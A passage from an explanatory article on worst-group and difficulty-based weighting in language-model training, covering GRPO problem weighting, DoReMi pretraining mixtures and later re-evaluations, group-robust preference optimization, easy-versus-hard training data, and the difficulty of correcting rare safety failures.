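These gains are not evidence for training on the very hardest problems, because early in training the weights favoured levels that were more solvable than the typical training problem. The definition of the loss may explain this. If the model never solves a problem, the advantages are all zero, and the loss is just the penalty for moving away from the starting model. A high loss therefore doesn't mean a high failure rate, and the method concentrates on problems that the model is beginning to solve.

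The last column of the table comes from a second method, which leaves the weights unchanged but varies how many answers the model writes at each level, keeping the average at four per problem. Panaganti and colleagues prove that gradient noise is lowest when the number of answers per problem at each level is proportional to √v, where v is the variance from a single answer. If v were the variance of the reward, p(1 − p), a problem with a 50% solve rate would get 2.3 times as many answers as one with a 5% solve rate. *Reinforce-Ada* instead gives more answers to problems with lower solve rates, because its goal is to find rare successes rather than to reduce noise.

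### Mixing pretraining text

Worst-group training has a longer history in pretraining, where developers must decide how much of each kind of text to use. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, set the mixture with two small models:

1. Train a reference model on an initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model with group DRO, treating each source of text as a group. Weight each source by its excess loss, which is the second model's loss minus the reference model's.
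3. Average the weights over this training run, and use them as the sampling proportions for a large model.

As with reducible holdout loss, the subtraction should keep the method from favouring text that no model can predict. When Xie and colleagues used only the second model's loss, which favours the hardest sources, they did not get the same gains.

On The Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, the method raised the share of general web text from 11% to 61% and cut scientific papers from arXiv from 10.5% to 0.4%. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the new mixture was 6.5 percentage points more accurate on five question-answering and completion tasks than one trained on the original mixture, and it matched that model's accuracy in 2.6 times fewer steps. It also predicted text from all 22 sources better, including those whose share had fallen. Finding the mixture took 8% of the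 computation needed to train the large model.

The mixture depended on the size of the small models. When they had 1 billion parameters instead of 280 million, the method gave the most extra weight to a different web collection, and the large model improved less. The 1-billion-parameter model trained with group DRO was worse than one trained normally, although a model of the same size trained on the resulting mixture was better. Xie and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from multiplying losses by weights instead of sampling the sources more often, and An and colleagues showed that this choice can matter.

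Later comparisons have been less favourable to DoReMi. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Aioli*, re-ran it on 160-million-parameter models with six combinations of sources. It beat an equal mixture in only three, and none of the existing methods they tested beat the equal mixture consistently. They show that DoReMi in effect assumes that training on one source improves the model only on that source, but training on web text, for example, may also help with books.

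*Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (Held, Paranjape and colleagues, 2025) compared nine data mixtures, including DoReMi with three different initial mixtures, on models of up to 4.1 billion parameters. UniMax performed best. It uses the sources as equally as possible while limiting how often any text repeats. It ignores difficulty and doesn't require training small models to choose the mixture.

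In *HERMES*, Qiao, Min and colleagues (2026) trained 1-billion-parameter models on documents they had grouped in four ways. The table gives average accuracy on 16 tasks, with one training run per score.

| How the documents were grouped | Equal weights | DoReMi weights |
|---|---|---|
| HERMES clusters | 41.6% | 40.3% |
| K-means clusters | 41.5% | 38.9% |
| Document format | 41.3% | 40.3% |
| Topic | 40.8% | 40.8% |

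Qiao and colleagues suggest that DoReMi gave extra weight to groups that had high losses but were of little use for the tests, such as badly scanned text and code templates. The reference model should have prevented some of this. One possible reason it didn't is that DoReMi's algorithm replaces each token's excess loss with zero if it is negative. If the second model's loss is 1 higher than the reference model's on half the tokens of a garbled page and 1 lower on the other half, the true average excess loss is zero, but the algorithm records 0.5, as if the model could still learn from the page.

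### Groups of annotators

Developers also train language models on human preferences, by showing people two answers and recording which one they prefer. Different groups may prefer different answers, and ordinary training mostly follows the largest group. To address this, *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applies group DRO across the groups of annotators. It uses the logistic loss, with a margin that grows as training favours the preferred answer over the rejected one. On global opinion survey data, this improved results for the worst-performing groups and narrowed the gaps between groups.

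A worst-group objective cannot settle a direct disagreement between groups. Suppose 90% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and the other 10% prefer B. Minimising the average loss gives the majority a loss of 0.11 and the minority 2.30. Minimising the worst group's loss gives both a loss of 0.69, which means the model has learned no preference. The model can do better only if the prompt indicates which group is asking.

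### Easy training data for hard tasks

Hard examples may be unnecessary if a model can learn a hard task from easy ones. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (2024). They adapted pretrained models of up to 70 billion parameters to answer questions ranging from third-grade science to college-level subjects. Models that learned from easy questions often did nearly as well on the hard ones as models that learned from hard questions. Hard questions also cost more to label and are mislabelled more often, so Hase and colleagues conclude that easy data can be the better choice even when a developer cares only about hard questions.

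Pikus and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, since training on the easiest tenth of the problems gave the smallest gain in five of their seven comparisons. Differences in training method probably explain much of the conflict. Hase and colleagues gave their models the correct answers, so an easy question could still show a model how to use what it had learned in pretraining. In GRPO, a model learns nothing from a problem it always solves. Easy data can therefore be enough for supervised training on a task the model nearly understands, but not for reinforcement learning on problems it has already mastered.

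### Rare safety failures

Few experiments have directly tested whether any of these methods reduces rare safety failures, such as a model occasionally giving dangerous instructions. The experiments on reasoning and pretraining measured mathematical accuracy, text prediction and general knowledge, and the preference experiments measured agreement with groups of people.

Rare failures may be hard to correct by giving a prompt a larger weight, because the weight changes nothing when all the sampled answers are safe. If a model fails on a prompt once in 10,000 answers, a set of eight answers contains a failure about 0.08% of the time, and the model would have to write about 6,900 answers to have an even chance of producing one. When a failure does appear in a set of eight, GRPO penalises it heavily, with an advantage of −2.65. Developers would first have to find prompts that trigger the failure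 more often, and they would need a checker that recognises it.
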